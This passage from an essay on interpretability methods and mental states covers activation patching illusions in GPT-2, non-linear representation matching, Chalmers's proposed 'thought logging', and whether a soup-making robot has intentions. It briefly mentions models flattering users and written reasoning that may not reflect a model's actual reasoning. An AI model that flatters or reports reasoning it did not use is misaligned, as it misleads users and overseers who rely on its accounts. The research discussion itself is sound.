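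Suppose researchers run the network on the input 1, which gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and copy in activity from a run on the input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit, adds 2 to each of the first two units. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The edit succeeds by switching on a unit that the network never uses, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

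They found a similar case in GPT-2. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". A training procedure searched one layer for a direction carrying the order of the names. Copying along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although copying the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they left out the part of the direction that later stages ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%.

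Another direction, in the main channel that carries information between layers, passed the same check. Editing along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so that on average the model preferred the wrong name. Without the ignored part, the reduction was 127.5%. Earlier research had suggested that the model passes information about the names along this channel. Not all such edits mislead, then, but a successful edit needs support from other evidence.

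Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say such cases are just facts about how networks represent things. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the suspicious direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They take this to mean that the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several parts of a model often share a job, so a part that moves the model's preference halfway still matters.

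Wu and colleagues argue that the third unit in the small network would also fail the check. Leaving out the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output gives (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But this list is shorter than length one, and rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output to the full 5. The bad direction also passes the rescaled check, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the check doesn't reject the good direction here, but it can't distinguish it from the bad one.

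Copying part of a network's activity can change its output more than copying all of it. In the same network, copying all three units changes the output from 1 to 5, but copying only along (1, 1, 1)/√3 changes it to 9. Copying only the rest of the activity would change it to −3. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Here they are 8 and −4, which add up to 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

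This matters because researchers often train a program to find the direction with the largest effect. On one benchmark, such directions typically scored two to three times as high as copying the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the program to match the effect of switching the whole input. Learned directions even had effects at places in the networks where copying the entire state had no significant effect.

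Makelov and colleagues recommend copying the whole state first and using the result as a baseline. If copying everything in one layer from a curry day leaves the robot making soup, then a direction in that layer that turns soup into curry is probably not where the robot keeps its intention. The exception would be a layer that contains two states whose effects cancel out, which they think is unlikely to be common.

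### Several explanations can fit

Even sound tests may support more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) compares two ways of explaining a network. Researchers can find a group of parts that reproduces some behaviour and then interpret it, or they can start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. With the first method, different groups of parts reproduced the same behaviour, and a single group had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different sets of directions within it.

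Suppose one researcher's algorithm for the robot has a step that stores "dinner: soup", and another's has only rules such as "if it is cold, buy leeks". If both pass every test so far, the next experiment should test a case where their predictions differ, such as a cold day on which the robot has announced curry. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a more pragmatic option: accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network well enough. That may be enough for engineering, but it doesn't settle whether the robot has a lasting state.

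The problem is worse if researchers may match algorithms to networks in any way they like. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, they look for a map between the algorithm's steps and patterns in the network. The match is good if changing a pattern affects the output as changing the corresponding step would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that the network has enough units.

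The reason is that a powerful enough map can recover the input from the network's activity, run the algorithm itself, and choose whatever activity produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues showed this with untrained language models that had random weights. On a task like the one about Mary and John, their maps achieved a perfect match with an algorithm that the models could not have been using.

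The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the maps in these experiments did work on examples the researchers had held back.

Simple maps are more informative because a complex map can find a state that isn't there. One of the models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a good control. If researchers can find "dinner: soup" in a robot that has never learned to cook, the state came from their map and not from the robot. However, a search restricted to linear maps can miss a real state, because networks may store some things in other ways.

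### Believed, wanted or intended?

Even if a pattern for leek soup passes all these checks, the robot may not intend to make soup. It may believe that a neighbour is bringing some, or want soup without having decided what to cook. Chalmers argues that interpretability research has mostly found concepts, such as "soup", and that two further steps are necessary. Researchers must identify the proposition that the concepts form, since "kill" and "humans" occur in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". They must then identify the system's attitude to that proposition.

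Chalmers proposes a long-term research programme called thought logging, which would build a system to record another system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log shows the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it, so he suggests recording only the active or most important attitudes.

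An extended log would also record a system's reasons by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. For Inspector Clouseau, it would show whether the train or the hotel led him to conclude that the butler was lying.

Existing methods each supply part of such a log. Causal tracing deals with one fact at a time, and the facts it finds can be fragile. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still fail to name it when asked what tower Rome has. To use probes, researchers must know in advance which statements are true. Sparse autoencoders can find millions of features without labels, but some of these features aren't concepts. A feature that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a tendency to flatter rather than a thought about flattery.

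Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress in extending probes from concepts to propositions. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations. But Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals. A model's written reasoning often states goals, but it may not reflect the model's actual reasoning and may leave out important attitudes.

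To tell beliefs, desires and intentions apart, researchers need to look at what a state does. Chalmers distinguishes theories that base a state's content on the information it carries from theories that base it on how the system uses the state. Many philosophers think both matter. If the robot believes that a neighbour is bringing soup, it should drop the belief when the neighbour cancels. If it only wants soup, it can want curry just as much. If it intends to make soup, it should look for leeks and stop planning curry. Researchers could copy the candidate state into the robot on a morning when it has not yet decided what to do. A desire should make the robot more likely to choose soup, while an intention should make it shop for the ingredients without first choosing between meals.

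### Can internal evidence decide?

Cappelen and Dever argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain has a module containing the rules of grammar. The speaker normally produces sentences by quick shortcuts, and the module only occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. Someone examining the brain during speech would see shortcuts and no rules. Cappelen and Dever say the speaker is still following the rules, and would be even if the corrections came from a linguist outside the speaker's head.

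This is a good reason to study how a network developed as well as what it does at one moment, but a less convincing argument that inner states don't matter for intentions. Following a rule may depend on past corrections, but a decision made at breakfast has to affect what happens at five, so something must preserve it until then. If it isn't stored in the network, researchers can look for it in the robot's notes or in the kitchen.

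Cappelen and Dever discuss networks that recognise animals to show that finding a representation isn't sufficient. Researchers may find the image that most strongly activates part of the network, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the part represents snouts. But the researchers supplied that description when they looked at the image. If thinking about Aristotle activated neurons in the shape of Argentina, nobody would conclude that the thought was about Argentina.

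The objection is strong against labelling a part by its appearance but weaker against testing what the part does. If activating the robot's "soup" pattern makes it buy leeks, take out the right pot and turn down an offer of curry, the label rests on the pattern's effects rather than on how it looks to a researcher. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that internal findings could support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument.

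Friedman and Duede take a more moderate position. They think research on networks' internals is worthwhile but should start from behaviour in varied settings. They draw on a 2017 critique of neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. A better example is research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers first studied these fish using signals that covered the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When researchers applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

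For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of a conversation the model can see. They cite Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics and then let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Someone who asked only once would have mistaken a temporary answer for a stable attitude.

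They also call for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Hiding the leeks at five o'clock would be a fairly severe test for the robot. If it chops only because there are leeks on the counter, it should stop making soup, but if it intends to make soup, it should look for the leeks, buy more or borrow some from a neighbour. Variations like this would improve the behavioural measures of intention and goal-directedness described earlier, since a system can appear to have a goal in one setting and not in another.

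But behaviour alone can't distinguish systems that act alike in every setting. Two robots might replace the missing leeks in the same way, one using a few units and the other using a direction across thousands of units. Cappelen and Dever accept that memorised answers can look like reasoning. Researchers can also test robots in only a limited number of settings. Two robots that acted alike in all of them may act differently in an emergency, and their internal differences may be the only warning.

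Friedman and Duede could answer that many practical questions don't depend on such differences. They are willing to set aside whether language models have mental states and ask how the models will behave. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on a model for a particular job, but it doesn't settle whether intentions need a mechanism of their own. The fish example suggests a way to combine the approaches, because the scientists learned what to look for inside by observing behaviour.

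### Which results would count

Strong evidence that the robot has a discrete intention would require several results. If researchers copied the candidate state from a curry day into the robot while it was cleaning, it would later buy coconut milk, try another shop if the market had none, and still feed the cat at four. Copying the whole state at the same place would have a similar effect, and the same search would find nothing in an untrained network. Together, these results would make it unlikely that the state only tracks the weather, controls a single habit, or is a product of the search. The number of units needed would then show how localised the intention is.

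Partial results would also be informative. If researchers can read a state but swapping it changes nothing, the state may only record what the robot is doing. Function vectors have some of the right effects, since they can start a task, but they change with the form of the answer, so they fall short on the test of new contexts.

Showing that no shared state exists is harder, because a search may fail only because the method was poor. Researchers could first try the method on a network with a known intention, such as the robot whose designers built in a node for each intention. If the method found that intention but nothing comparable in the soup robot, habits could plausibly explain the soup robot's behavior. If hiding the leeks also stopped it from making soup, habits would be the best explanation.

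Suppose, however, that the robot replaces the leeks, turns down curry and overcomes every other obstacle, while searches of this quality still find no shared state. Dennett would say it intends to make soup. Anyone who holds that an intention must be an internal state would say it doesn't, or that the state remains undiscovered. If further searches made an undiscovered state very unlikely, the two sides could agree about everything the robot does and contains, but they would still disagree about what an intention has to be.

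The demand for discreteness raises a similar problem. Removing the soup state might make the robot forget the cat one day in ten. An experiment can measure that overlap but can't determine how much is too much for the states to count as discrete. If the robot's plan depended partly on a shopping bag left by the door, measurements could show what the bag contributed, but not whether to count it as part of the intention or as a reminder.
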